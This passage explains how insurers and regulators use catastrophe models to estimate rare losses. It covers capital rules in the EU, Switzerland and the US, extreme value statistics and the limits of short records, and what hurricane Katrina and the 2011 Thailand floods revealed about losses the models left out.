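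The 0.5% in Solvency II applies to all of the company's measurable risks together, including falls in the value of its investments and failures by others to pay what they owe. The required capital is therefore not simply the amount needed for a 1-in-200-year hurricane, and the catastrophe model supplies one part of the calculation.

The EU is revising these rules. The amended directive takes effect on 30 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Solvency II Assessing the Implications of the EU's Amending Directive*. The European Commission published detailed amendments in February 2026. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) reports that the changes to capital requirements focus on long-term shareholdings and securitised debt, not on catastrophes.

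Switzerland uses tail value at risk. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über die Beaufsichtigung von privaten Versicherungsunternehmen* (2023), in force since January 2024, an insurer needs enough capital that its net assets a year later would average at least zero across the worst 1% of outcomes. *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018), from the Swiss regulator FINMA, describes the standard more loosely as capital to survive a "once-in-a-century" event. The standard is stricter than that, because the average includes everything worse than the once-in-a-century outcome.

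Insurers often hold much more capital than the rules require. FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024) covers 131 companies, which together held 192.5 billion Swiss francs in January 2024 against a requirement of 75.9 billion.

US regulators set a separate charge for catastrophes within a wider capital formula. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators, publishes the instructions in *Calculation of Catastrophe Risk Charge RCAT* (2025). Insurers report their modelled losses for the worst year in 50, 100, 250 and 500, but only the worst year in 100 affects the charge. They can use any approved commercial model, a combination of several or, with a regulator's permission, their own. The NAIC prefers losses from the aggregate curve but also accepts the occurrence curve if the insurer manages its risk that way.

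The charge is the loss after reinsurance, plus 1.8% of the amount reinsurers would owe (for most kinds of reinsurer), to allow for the risk that they don't pay. In the five-event example, the 100-year loss is $400 million. If reinsurance pays the part between $150 million and $400 million, the charge is $150 million plus 1.8% of $250 million, or $154.5 million. But the insurer would pay $750 million if event A happened. Extending the reinsurance to cover losses up to $1,000 million would cut that payment to $150 million without changing the charge.

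The formula squares the charge for each peril, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total, because the worst years for different perils are unlikely to coincide. Charges of $60 million for hurricanes and $80 million for earthquakes combine to $100 million.

Until recently only those two perils counted. The NAIC added wildfire in 2026, after its staff estimated that this would have moved only two companies into closer scrutiny on 2024 figures and none on 2025 figures. In June its working groups agreed to add severe thunderstorms, including hail and tornadoes, according to the minutes in *Joint Meeting of the Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital (E) Working Group* (2026). The NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2026), released for comment in July, would add them for 2027 reports.

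The three standards can be compared by applying each to the five-event example, ignoring reinsurance and all other risks:

| Rule | Measure | Original example | If event A cost $5,000 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | 99.5% value at risk | $600 million | $600 million |
| Swiss test | 99% tail value at risk | $580 million | $1,380 million |
| US catastrophe charge | 99% value at risk | $400 million | $400 million |

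The EU and Swiss results are almost the same in the original example, although the EU's 99.5% looks stricter than Switzerland's 99%. Only the Swiss result changes when the largest event gets worse.

Rating agencies, which publish opinions on whether insurers will be able to pay their claims, also apply their own tests. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that they too require insurers to submit catastrophe model results. The law doesn't require insurers to pass these tests, but an insurer that fails one may get a lower rating and lose customers who want a financially strong company.

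### Did the models prevent failures in 2011?

Disasters in 2011 tested whether insurers held enough capital. Earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand, floods in Thailand and tornadoes in the United States caused about $110 billion of insured losses. Verisk contrasts them with Hurricane Andrew, which caused much smaller losses but left at least 11 insurers insolvent. In its brochure, Verisk writes that the 2011 disasters did not cause "the insolvency of a single company" and calls this "a testament to the importance of catastrophe modeling".

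Verisk sells catastrophe models, and the brochure gives no evidence for either the count or the cause. The count appears to be wrong, because after the Christchurch earthquakes the small New Zealand insurer Western Pacific went into liquidation and the government had to rescue AMI, one of the country's largest home insurers.

Failures do seem to have been rare for such a large loss, but 2011 was less extreme than the total suggests. AIR Worldwide's *Taking A Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* uses the firm's global exceedance curve to estimate an average annual loss of $59 billion and a 100-year loss of $206 billion. The 2011 losses were less than twice that average and about half of the 100-year loss, so an industry with enough capital for a 1-in-100-year loss should have survived them easily.

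The 2011 losses also fell on many insurers in several countries, whereas Andrew's fell mostly on one part of Florida. Most of the companies that failed after Andrew were very small. A better comparison would measure each insurer's 2011 losses against its capital.

Insurers could also have survived because they held more capital than in 1992, or because they had bought more reinsurance. Models may well have contributed to both, since insurers use them to decide how much of each they need. But regulators and rating agencies were also pressing insurers to hold capital, and an insurer can buy a lot of reinsurance out of caution alone. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare insurers that had similar losses and resources but relied on models to different degrees, and Verisk's brochure doesn't make that comparison.

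## Estimating rare losses from short records

European insurers must estimate their 200-year loss, but good records of Atlantic hurricanes go back only about a century, and records of many other perils are shorter. Modellers can learn little about such a rare loss from statistics alone, so they add other kinds of evidence, each with its own assumptions.

### What a century of data can show

If a disaster has a 0.5% chance of striking in any year, and years are independent, the chance that a 100-year record contains no such disaster is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. An insurer that looked only at the record would probably find no example of the loss its capital is meant to cover.

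Now suppose the record contains one such disaster. The obvious estimate is one every 100 years, but very different rates could have produced the same record. If the disaster came every 18 years on average, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one in a century. If it came every 3,950 years, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. The 95% confidence interval for the return period therefore runs from about 18 to 3,950 years. If each disaster costs $1 billion, the interval for the expected cost runs from about $250,000 to $56 million a year.

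A record with no disasters gives only an upper bound on the annual rate. If the rate were 3% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of a century without a disaster, so an insurer with such a record can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 3%. But it can't rule out a disaster that strikes once every 35 years on average. These figures assume that the hazard stayed the same for the whole century.

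### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Statisticians can get more from the record by using losses that are large but less rare. Extreme value theory shows that, for many kinds of data, the values above a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If a loss X passes the threshold u, the chance that it also passes some higher amount x is:

P(X > x | X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

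Here σ sets the scale of the losses above the threshold, and the shape parameter ξ sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve, with no maximum but a thin tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and losses many times larger than any on record remain plausible. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) reports that researchers often find a positive ξ for rainfall and a negative one for temperature.

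If losses above the threshold occur λ times a year, the 200-year loss is:

x = u + (σ/ξ) · [(200λ)^ξ − 1]

Suppose an insurer loses more than $100 million once every ten years on average, and σ is $100 million. The shape parameter then has these effects:

| Shape parameter ξ | 200-year loss | 1,000-year loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $325 million | $401 million | $600 million |
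| 0 | $400 million | $561 million | no limit |
| 0.2 | $510 million | $856 million | no limit |
| 0.4 | $679 million | $1,427 million | no limit |

Increasing the shape parameter ξ from 0 to 0.2 raises the 200-year loss by 28% and the 1,000-year loss by 53%. But a century of data would include only about ten losses above the threshold. With n such losses, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.38 for a true value of 0.2. With an error that large, the insurer could hardly rule out any row of the table. To cut the standard error to 0.05, it would need almost 600 large losses, or nearly 6,000 years of data.

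A simulated atmosphere provides longer records for testing the method. In *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, the uncertainty in the shape parameter was at most 21% of the estimate with 1,000 yearly maxima and at most 45% with 300. With 50 or 100, it could be many times the estimate.

Lowering the threshold adds data, but smaller losses may follow a different curve. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* warns that adding small events can make an estimate look more precise without making it more accurate in the tail. Even when the paper assumes the right family of curves, its tail probabilities differ by a factor of 14 across the 90% confidence range for the shape parameter.

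Short records also tend to make extremes look rarer than they are. In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) generated thousands of artificial 50-year records from a known distribution. They fitted a closely related curve to each record by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. On average, new values exceeded the estimated 200-year level 2.24 times as often as they should have, or about once every 89 years.

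This happens because overestimates and underestimates have unequal effects. If an estimate of the 200-year level is too high, the chance of exceeding it can fall from 0.5% to no lower than zero, but if the estimate is too low, the chance can rise to 2% or 3%. Jewson and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by averaging over many plausible parameter values instead of picking the best one. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports that maximum likelihood also tends to underestimate the shape parameter itself when 60 or fewer values are above the threshold.

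### Why a longer simulation does not help

Modellers distinguish between chance and lack of knowledge, which Guin, a Verisk executive, calls "aleatory" and "epistemic" uncertainty. Miller explains the difference with dice in *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization*. A player who knows the dice are fair still can't predict the next roll, because it depends on chance. A player who doesn't know whether they are fair faces epistemic uncertainty as well, and can reduce it by watching more rolls.

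A catastrophe model simulates chance very well, but it can't show whether its storm frequency is right, because the modeller sets that frequency before the simulation starts. Suppose a hurricane has struck a town once in 100 years, and the modeller sets the frequency at 1% a year. A simulation of 100,000 years will produce about 1,000 strikes, give or take 60, which implies a return period between 94 and 107 years. The historical record, however, is still consistent with any return period from 18 to 3,950 years.

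Longer simulations fill gaps between past storms and reduce the error that comes from simulating too few years. In 1999 Miller, of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, compared that error with the error from the short historical record. The comparison used an early catastrophe bond, whose investors would lose money after a costly enough hurricane. With 10,000 simulated years, simulation error alone put the 99th percentile of the investors' expected loss 25% above the central estimate, and 40,000 years would have cut this to 12.5%. For three comparable sets of policies, the short record put the 99th percentile 190% to 230% above the central estimate, and halving that would take four times as much history.

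Miller estimated how much a commercial model's results might have changed if chance had produced a different century of storms. About 210 hurricanes had struck the eastern United States in the previous 100 years. Miller fitted a curve to the model's losses, drew 210 artificial losses from it, and fitted a new curve to those. After 500 repetitions, the 90% interval ran from about half to 2.5 times the model's estimate for return periods between 80 and 1,000 years. The interval was a lower bound on the total uncertainty because it left out errors in the damage curves and in the choice of model.

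Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) describes an attempt to include those other errors. For an insurer with policies across the United States, the true 100-year loss had about a 68% chance of being between 50% and 230% of the model's figure. The broker advised reading a modeled loss of $1,117,243,572 as about $1 billion, though it could be $0.5 billion or $2.5 billion. An updated estimate narrowed the range to 60% to 190%, according to Canadian Underwriter's *insurers should use multi model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011).

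These ranges depend on rough assumptions about errors that nobody can measure directly. The effect of having fewer storms is easier to calculate. Florida has had about 30% of recorded major US hurricane landfalls, so Guy Carpenter estimated that sampling error alone would make the range about 1.8 times as wide for an insurer whose policies are all in Florida. The three main vendors gave Florida's commission their own ranges for the state hurricane fund's 100-year loss, and Guy Carpenter judged all three too narrow.

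### What modellers add to the record

The most important addition is to build rare storms from common components. A very large loss may require a strong, unusually wide storm that makes landfall near a city. If one storm in ten is strong enough, one in ten is wide enough and one in five makes landfall near a city, then one in 500 meets all three conditions, provided they are independent. The modeller can estimate each fraction from many storms, even if no storm on record met all three conditions. But strength and size are not independent, so the modeller has to assume that the relationship between them in past storms also holds for storms more extreme than any in the data.

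Hall and Jewson, in *Predicting hurricane regional landfall rates*, tested whether this approach improves on counting local landfalls. They divided the North American coast into 39 segments and left out each year from 1950 to 2003 in turn. They predicted each segment's landfalls in the missing year, first from the segment's own history and then from a model of storm tracks across the whole Atlantic. The track model did better on 34 segments.

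The track model did better despite its bias. It produced 12% too few landfalls over the whole coast, according to *SST and North American Tropical Cyclone Landfall* (2008). But it drew on the full paths of all storms, which gave it about 100 times as much data, and in most places the gain in precision outweighed the bias. This is good evidence that simulated storms can improve estimates of how often hurricanes reach a stretch of coast. Hall and Jewson left open whether the result also holds for intense storms, which cause most of the largest losses.

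A newer storm model had mixed results with intense storms. *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (2026) compares 3,600 simulated years with observations from 1979 to 2015. The return periods agreed in Miami, Shanghai and several other cities. In Hong Kong, Manila and Taipei, the model produced far too few storms with winds above 45 metres per second (about 100 miles per hour). The observations cover only 37 years, so even good agreement is weak evidence that the model is accurate for a 200-year storm.

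**Pooling.** Modellers can also pool data from similar places. Forty years of records from each of fifty river valleys add up to 2,000 valley-years, which should include about ten 200-year floods. This method assumes that the valleys are alike and flood independently, because one storm that floods ten valleys provides much less information than ten separate storms. Dam engineers use a version of it when they take a severe storm from one place and work out where else it could have happened.

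Some evidence for pooling comes from neural networks that forecast the weather. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on an April 2024 storm that brought Dubai almost twice as much rain in 12 hours as any storm there in the networks' training data. Two of the three forecast it well, and they seem to have learned from similar storms elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, a network trained without any hurricanes of Category 3 or above failed to forecast Category 5 storms. A network trained without those hurricanes in only one ocean could still forecast Category 5 storms there. These results suggest that strong storms in one region can help a network forecast strong storms in another, and that weak storms are a poor substitute. But the experiments tested forecasts of individual storms, not estimates of how often they occur.

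**Physical limits.** Physics can rule out some events. Dam engineers have traditionally estimated the most rain that could fall on an area, partly by taking the worst recorded storms and increasing their moisture to a plausible maximum. A limit stops a fitted curve from producing impossible storms, but it doesn't give the frequency of storms just below it, and a limit that is too low would exclude storms that could happen. Paciorek and Cooley report that the US National Academies proposed in 2024 to replace this maximum with an amount of rain that has an extremely low annual chance of being exceeded.

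To estimate such amounts, the Academies recommended simulating the weather on a very large scale. Paciorek and Cooley used a neural network to generate 10,560 years of weather, and the standard error of their 10,000-year rainfall estimates was generally below 15%. But most of the network's training data came from a few decades after 1940. In 56% of locations, the simulated rainfall had a negative shape parameter, although earlier studies had usually found positive ones. Those studies may have set their thresholds too low, or the network may make extreme rain too rare. More simulated years could not settle the question, and Paciorek and Cooley write that checking the most extreme events is "by definition difficult or impossible".

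*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds that AI weather models underestimate how large and how frequent record heat, cold and wind will be. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, nevertheless proposes using them to build event sets for insurers. Gao ran a trial of 50 simulated years and left validation for later. The full method would also adjust the simulated storms to match the region's short historical record, so the estimated frequencies would still depend on that record.

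Geologists can extend the record by finding traces of older events. A storm surge may wash sand into a coastal lake, leaving a layer between beds of mud. A large earthquake may break layers of soil, and geologists can see the breaks by digging a trench across the fault. They can then estimate when each event happened by dating the material above and below these traces. Ten sand layers in 2,000 years would give a 95% interval for the return period of about 110 to 420 years, far narrower than a century of observations could provide.

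But geologists have to assume that every sufficiently large event left a mark and that later events did not erase it. They also have to infer the size of the storm or earthquake from what remains. A lake may collect sand from weaker storms after the beach in front of it erodes. The climate of 1,500 years ago may also have produced more hurricanes than today's. According to Guin, Verisk uses trench data where they exist, but only to supplement the historical record.

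**Near misses.** Hurricane Andrew missed downtown Miami. A modeller can move the storm's track north so that it hits downtown, keep everything else the same and calculate the loss. A small change in the weather might have caused that shift, so the counterfactual storm was perhaps about as likely as the real one. An insurer that studied only the actual loss would overlook the loss this other storm could have caused.

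*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) uses a weather model to search for small changes in starting conditions that would have made past hurricanes turn out differently. Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. In one altered version, it turned west and struck the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 millibars lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes.

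These experiments show that a storm is physically plausible, at least in the weather model. They don't show how often it would occur, because the program searched for a bad outcome instead of drawing changes at random. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* quotes two climate scientists who argue that predicting an unprecedented storm is useful only if the prediction includes a probability. To calculate that probability, the modeller must estimate how likely each change was. Moving Andrew up and down the coast also produces many possible losses, but it doesn't add to the single observation of a storm that strong.

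When there is too little data, modellers may ask several experts for a range of values and combine the answers. One common method is to first ask the experts questions with known answers, then give more weight to those whose ranges were accurate and reasonably narrow. This assumes that people who do well on those questions will also be good at estimating the frequency of a disaster that nobody has seen. Experts may know about physical mechanisms that a fitted curve doesn't include. But they have mostly studied the same short record, so agreement among ten experts is weaker evidence than ten independent observations would be.

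### Testing models against past losses

A model whose estimate comes close to an actual loss may still be no better than a simple guess. In the 1880s a forecaster predicted each day whether there would be a tornado and was right 96.6% of the time, but a forecast of "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2% of the time. *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* (Pielke, Landsea and colleagues, 1999) uses this example to argue that catastrophe models should also have to beat a simple baseline.

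Their baseline was the historical record, adjusted to estimate what each past hurricane would cost today. This adjustment, called normalisation, multiplies the original loss by the growth in prices, in wealth per person and in the population of the affected counties. The New England hurricane of 1938 caused $306 million of damage. By 1995, prices had risen by a factor of 11.75, wealth per person by 2.224 and the local population by 2.08:

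$306 million × 11.75 × 2.224 × 2.08 = $16.6 billion

Suppose this method estimates an insurer's loss from a new storm at $100 million, and the actual loss is $150 million. A model that predicted $175 million would have shown skill. A model that predicted $200 million would have done no better than the baseline, and one that predicted $50 million would have done worse.

Pielke and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison with AIR's hurricane model. AIR estimated the insured losses if the storms of 1952 to 1995 had struck in 1998, and the total was 56% of the normalised losses, which include uninsured damage. Insurers had covered about 50% of the damage in recent hurricanes, so the model's total was reasonable. But AIR used historical storms, so the comparison, like the firm's estimate for Andrew, could not test whether the model simulates storms at the right frequency. It was not a fully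 independent test of the damage curves either, because modellers build them partly from past claims.

The baseline has its own errors, because normalisation makes no direct allowance for stronger building codes and the results depend on which counties researchers treat as affected. Miami had only about 100,000 residents when a hurricane struck in 1926, according to Pielke (2005) in *Catastrophe Models*. Pielke later calculated that a repeat in 2022 would have cost more than $260 billion, the highest figure for any US hurricane since 1900. Another normalisation ranks Hurricane Katrina first, at $234 billion.

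The normalised record is more useful for estimating average losses than rare, extreme ones. Weinkle and colleagues (2018) count 206 hurricane landfalls in the continental United States from 1900 to 2017, with normalised damage averaging just under $17 billion a year. If a model's average were three times higher, the modeller would need a good explanation. But a repeat of the 1926 hurricane would cost more than a decade of average losses, so even the average depends on whether the record includes such a storm.

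Some parts of a model are therefore much easier to check than others:

| Part of the model | Evidence that can test it | What stays largely untested |
|---|---|---|
| Storm frequency | Landfall counts on each stretch of coast | Frequency of the strongest storms in one place |
| Wind | Instrument readings from past storms | Winds in storms stronger than any on record |
| Damage | Insurance claims and engineering tests | Damage at wind speeds with few claims |
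| Policy terms | Contracts | New legal interpretations after a disaster |
| Average annual loss | Normalised losses | The share that comes from the rarest events |
| 200-year loss | Long geological records, where they exist | Most of the estimate |

Waiting for new disasters is a slow way to test an estimate of the 200-year loss. Suppose a model gives a loss a return period of 200 years, but the true return period could be 100 years. The chance of at least one such loss in the next 50 years is 22% if the model is right and 39% if the true figure is 100 years, so in both cases the most likely outcome is that no such loss occurs.

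Pooling the results of many models would be faster. If 40 regions have independent disasters, they should together suffer about five 200-year losses in 25 years. If the models were right, there would be only a 3% chance of ten or more. Insurers would have to save the original predictions and share their losses, and Pielke and colleagues proposed a central store of both. In an essay from the same year, Pielke wrote that "no one knows how well the models actually perform", and suggested that some users had little reason to find out. Firms that created and traded catastrophe bonds needed a model to estimate the risk, but other companies would bear most of the loss if the estimate was wrong.

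## Hurricane Katrina, the Thailand floods and losses the models left out

After a disaster, modellers can run the actual storm, flood or fire through a catastrophe model and compare the result with what insurers eventually pay. The comparison tests the model's damage curves, the insurers' exposure data and the treatment of policy terms. As with AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, it is a poor test of whether the model is right about how often such disasters happen. Even a close match may come from errors that cancel out.

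Insurers often learn more from a large gap between modelled and actual losses than from a close match, because they can see from the claims what the model lacked. Part of the gap may be non-modelled loss, which comes from a peril, place or mechanism that the model leaves out. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Thailand floods of 2011 both caused large non-modelled losses.

### The estimates for Katrina

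Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on August 29, 2005. Within days the three main modelling firms had published estimates of the insured loss, none above $26 billion (PropertyCasualty360, 2005). RMS soon inspected the damage and raised its range to between $20 billion and $35 billion (Insurance Journal, *RMS Revises Hurricane Katrina Loss Estimate to $20-$35 Billion*, 2005). A week later it added the flooding of New Orleans to its estimate and raised the range again.

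| Date in 2005 | AIR | EQECAT | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At landfall | $12–26 billion | $9–16 billion | $10–25 billion |
| August 30 | $18–25 billion | | |
| September 2 | | $9–17 billion | $20–35 billion |
| September 9 | | | $40–60 billion |
| September 28 | $26.1 billion | | |

In October, ISO (2005), a company that collects claims data from insurers, put the loss at $34.4 billion. Five years after the storm, private insurers had paid $41.1 billion on 1.7 million claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010).

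The final loss was 58% above the top of the highest initial range. AIR's final estimate, which AIR Worldwide (2005) described as covering wind, surge and flood, was 36% too low. RMS's last range contained the final loss, but it was $20 billion wide and RMS published it more than a week after the flood began.

Verisk, which now owns AIR, later wrote that AIR's flood analysis had come within 5% of the eventual claims total. That is hard to reconcile with the $26.1 billion estimate AIR published at the time, which was 24% below even ISO's first count.

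### What the hurricane models lacked

The reinsurance broker Holborn (2005) told actuaries in September that all the early estimates were too low "because of non-modeled exposures". The most obvious omission was levee failure. Katrina's eye passed east of New Orleans, and many people thought the city had escaped the worst. Then the levees broke, and water covered up to 80% of the city. RMS attributed $15 billion to $25 billion of its final range to this flood.

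Hurricanes had flooded parts of New Orleans in 1915, 1947 and 1965, so modellers had reason to consider another flood. *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats*, a presentation for RMS (Ellingson, 2007), notes that Katrina's floodwater in 2005 was up to five feet deeper than in 1965 and reached seven times as many houses. To simulate such a flood, modellers need to estimate the chance that each levee fails and map where the water would go. AIR had hired its first flood modeller only four months before Katrina. According to Verisk, he spent a week tracing the edge of the flood on aerial photographs and comparing it with ground heights to estimate the depth.

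Katrina's storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes ashore, rose above 25 feet in parts of Mississippi. Catastrophe models had not simulated surge explicitly before this period, according to Insurance Journal's *How Catastrophe Experts Model Hurricane-Induced Storm Surge* (2013). People on that coast considered Hurricane Camille, a Category 5 storm in 1969, the worst case. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by landfall, but its surge was higher. Ellingson argued that a storm's category was a poor guide to its surge, which also depends on the storm's size and how much water it has already set in motion.

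AIR Worldwide (2005) estimated that water had caused $44 billion of property damage, about half of it in New Orleans and half from surge elsewhere. But AIR could not tell insurers how much of this they would have to pay. Standard private policies covered wind and excluded flood, which homeowners could insure through a federal programme. When a house had suffered both, adjusters had to decide which had caused the damage, and in New Orleans the flood followed the wind so quickly that there was little time to inspect houses in between. Each additional tenth of the water damage that private insurers had to cover would cost them $4.4 billion.

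The federal programme eventually paid $16.1 billion. Only 2% of homeowners' claims in Louisiana and Mississippi went to mediation or court, according to the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. That figure doesn't include customers who accepted a low offer, and the institute doesn't say how much money the disputed claims involved.

Errors in the exposure data made the estimates worse. Casinos in Biloxi, Mississippi, floated on barges, and Verisk recalls that insurers had coded some of them incorrectly. If an insurer enters a barge as an ordinary building on land, the model applies the wrong damage curve, however well it simulates the storm. A few months after Katrina, the heads of RMS and AIR both complained of "garbage in, garbage out", according to Insurance Journal (2006).

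Even with correct data, the model would not have predicted some of the claims. AIR's clients reported large losses from hotels that had suffered little damage. When AIR staff called the hotels, they found that many had stayed closed because the whole region had shut down. The model based its estimates of lost income on physical damage, so it missed most of these losses.

The long evacuation also made the physical damage worse. Rain entered houses through broken roofs and torn air-conditioning ducts, and many stayed wet in the summer heat for two weeks before anyone could start drying them. A curve that gives the damage at each wind speed doesn't include how much worse a wet house gets while its owners are away.

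### How higher repair costs increase an insured loss

After a large disaster, thousands of homeowners need roofers and building materials at once, so prices rise. Insurers call this demand surge. RMS treated it as one part of "loss amplification", along with damage that grows during delays, less careful checking of claims, and political pressure on insurers to pay for things their policies exclude.

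Suppose that demand surge raises every repair cost by 20%. The $400,000 house from the earlier example had $40,000 of damage and an $8,000 deductible, so the insurer owed $32,000. The repairs now cost $48,000, but the deductible is still $8,000, so the insurer owes $40,000, or 25% more.

The effect differs from house to house:

| House | Original damage | Deductible | Original insured loss | Insured loss after a 20% rise | Increase |
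|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $8,400 | 40% |
| Near the coast | $40,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 | $40,000 | 25% |
| Beachfront | $200,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 | $230,000 | 21% |
| Near the coast, destroyed | $400,000 | $8,000 | $392,000 | $400,000 | 2% |

The increase is largest where the deductible had removed much of the loss. The policy limit caps the payment for the destroyed house at $400,000, and the owner must pay the rest.

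The order of the calculation therefore matters. Florida's public hurricane model adds its allowance for higher repair costs after subtracting the deductible. A 20% allowance would then raise the $32,000 loss to only $38,400, which is $1,600 too low unless the modellers had increased the allowance to compensate.

Estimates of demand surge vary widely. Xactware, a Verisk company that tracks building costs, found that prices rose about 6% more than expected after Katrina and three other hurricanes, but only 2% after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to Insurance Journal. Verisk (2026) reports that labour shortages and delays have raised losses by 20% to 30% or more after large catastrophes. Verisk's higher estimate probably includes costs that build up while homeowners wait for repairs, as well as price increases.

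A 6% rise in prices would increase the insured loss on the $400,000 house by 7.5%. The final Katrina loss was 57% above AIR's last estimate, so higher prices can explain only a small part of the difference. Modellers also had few examples of demand surge. Until 2017, the industry based its view of it on Katrina and three hurricanes from 2004, according to AIR Worldwide's *Insights into Economic Demand Surge After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma* (2020).

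In Verisk's current models, the allowance for demand surge depends on the size of the disaster. Demand surge could add 23% to the cost of a 100-year hurricane in the United States, but adds only about 2% to average annual losses from inland floods.

### Changes after Katrina, and a more accurate estimate

RMS began using the term "Super Cat" for disasters in which secondary effects, such as a levee failure or a long evacuation, cause much of the loss. The modelling firms added explicit storm surge simulations and pressed insurers for better data. They also raised the frequency of hurricanes in their event sets. RMS released new models of windstorms in the Gulf of Mexico, offshore energy and the Caribbean.

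The existing models performed better for Hurricane Rita, which struck near the border of Texas and Louisiana less than four weeks after Katrina. AIR Worldwide estimated the insured loss at $4.8 billion, close to an early claims total of $4.7 billion in a presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society. AIR's engineers had found significant wind damage to roofs and walls in the more populated areas, and little or none around Houston. Hurricane models had more claims data for estimating wind damage to roofs and walls than for any other kind of damage.

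This is good evidence that AIR could estimate the cost of a storm that caused mostly wind damage. But AIR surveyed the damage before making its final estimate, and the claims total was still preliminary.

### Thailand's flooded factories

Floods in Thailand killed more than 800 people between July and December 2011. The World Bank put the economic cost at $45.7 billion. Fewer than 1% of households had flood insurance, so most of the insured loss came from seven industrial estates north of Bangkok, where the water was up to three metres deep.

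Guy Carpenter's *Thailand Flood 2011* (2012) reports that none of Thailand's industrial estates had flooded in the 40 years before 2011. Their dykes had kept out a major flood in 1995. In 2011 the operators reportedly raised the dykes with sandbags instead of heavy machinery, which they feared would damage the dykes, and the sandbags gave way.

Ordinary business interruption insurance covers income a factory loses because of damage to its own property. Contingent business interruption insurance covers income it loses because of damage to a supplier or customer, as the law firm Reed Smith (2011) explains. If a car plant in Ohio earns $2 million a day and closes for 20 days because a flooded Thai supplier can't deliver a part, the undamaged plant could claim $40 million, before any deductible or limit. Its insurer would have recorded the building in Ohio, but probably would not have known that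 a flood in Thailand could interrupt the plant's income.

The car industry had many such connections. Honda's Thai factory flooded, and the resulting shortage of electronic parts forced the company to cut production in North America. Toyota's Thai plants stayed dry but closed for lack of parts. Over about five weeks, Toyota built 87,000 fewer vehicles in Thailand and 40,000 fewer in Japan, and it cut back work in six other countries.

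The water also reached about 120 of Nissan's suppliers. But Nissan had strengthened its supply chain after the Japanese earthquake that March, and the flood did not affect its production in North America, Europe or China. To estimate such losses, an insurer would need to know where each company's suppliers are and how quickly the company could replace them.

Thailand also made 43% of the world's hard disk drives, according to *2011 Thai Floods* (Yokota, Kawakami and Horie, 2013). The drive manufacturer Western Digital estimated its flood costs at $225 million to $275 million (Law Journal Newsletters, 2012). Analysts expected worldwide drive production to fall by up to 30% in the last quarter of 2011.

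The total insured loss was hard to establish even after the floods. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, first estimated $8 billion to $11 billion, according to ProgramBusiness. By April 2012 the estimates had risen to $15 billion to $20 billion, as loss adjusters reached the factories. Later that year Insurance Journal (2012) reported a Swiss Re figure of $12 billion, but the lawyers Johnston, Wongkaweepairot and colleagues put the total above $15 billion.

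Japanese insurers had the largest losses because they covered many of the factories. The five worst affected had net commercial claims of $4.2 billion from the Thai floods, more than twice the $2 billion from the Japanese earthquake. Yokota and colleagues, who are actuaries at Japanese insurers, write that the loss was a surprise because no major vendor sold a model of Thai floods, insurers had not tracked how much they covered in one area, and they had trouble finding out where their customers' suppliers were.

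AIR Worldwide adds that insurers had not thought of Thailand as prone to catastrophes. But they could have noticed part of the danger without a catastrophe model, because the seven estates held roughly $20 billion of insured property and business income on a flood plain. An insurer could have found its share by adding up its policies there, as fire insurers had once done with pins in a map. It would have needed more information from its customers to find the contingent losses.

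At least one flood model did exist, which the broker Guy Carpenter had helped to develop for the lower Chao Phraya basin in 2008. Guy Carpenter compared it with the 2011 flood and judged the results satisfactory, because the model had shown that the area around Don Mueang airport could flood. This is weak evidence for the model, since Guy Carpenter was assessing its own model and did not publish a modelled loss to compare with the claims.

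Estimates still differ on how often losses like those from the Thailand floods should occur. JBA Risk Management's *Are you prepared for the next Thailand flood?* gives the direct damage a return period of 43 years. Industry estimates that include business interruption and other losses range from 60 to 200 years. The premium needed to cover the same loss is more than three times as high at 60 years as at 200.

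Rainfall records alone aren't enough to estimate how often a flood like the one in 2011 happens. According to JBA, more rain fell in 2006 without causing any serious flooding. The 2011 flood also depended on wet soil, high sea levels, dyke failures and how reservoirs were managed. Guy Carpenter concluded that heavy rain had made a flood unavoidable, but that releasing water from two large dams earlier could have made it less severe.

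JBA released a flood model for Thailand soon afterwards, followed by models for nearby countries. Many contingent policies had covered any supplier, but insurers began to ask for the suppliers' names and to seek higher prices and lower limits for this cover. The names let an insurer add up the policies that depend on one factory, but they may not reveal the companies that supply those suppliers.

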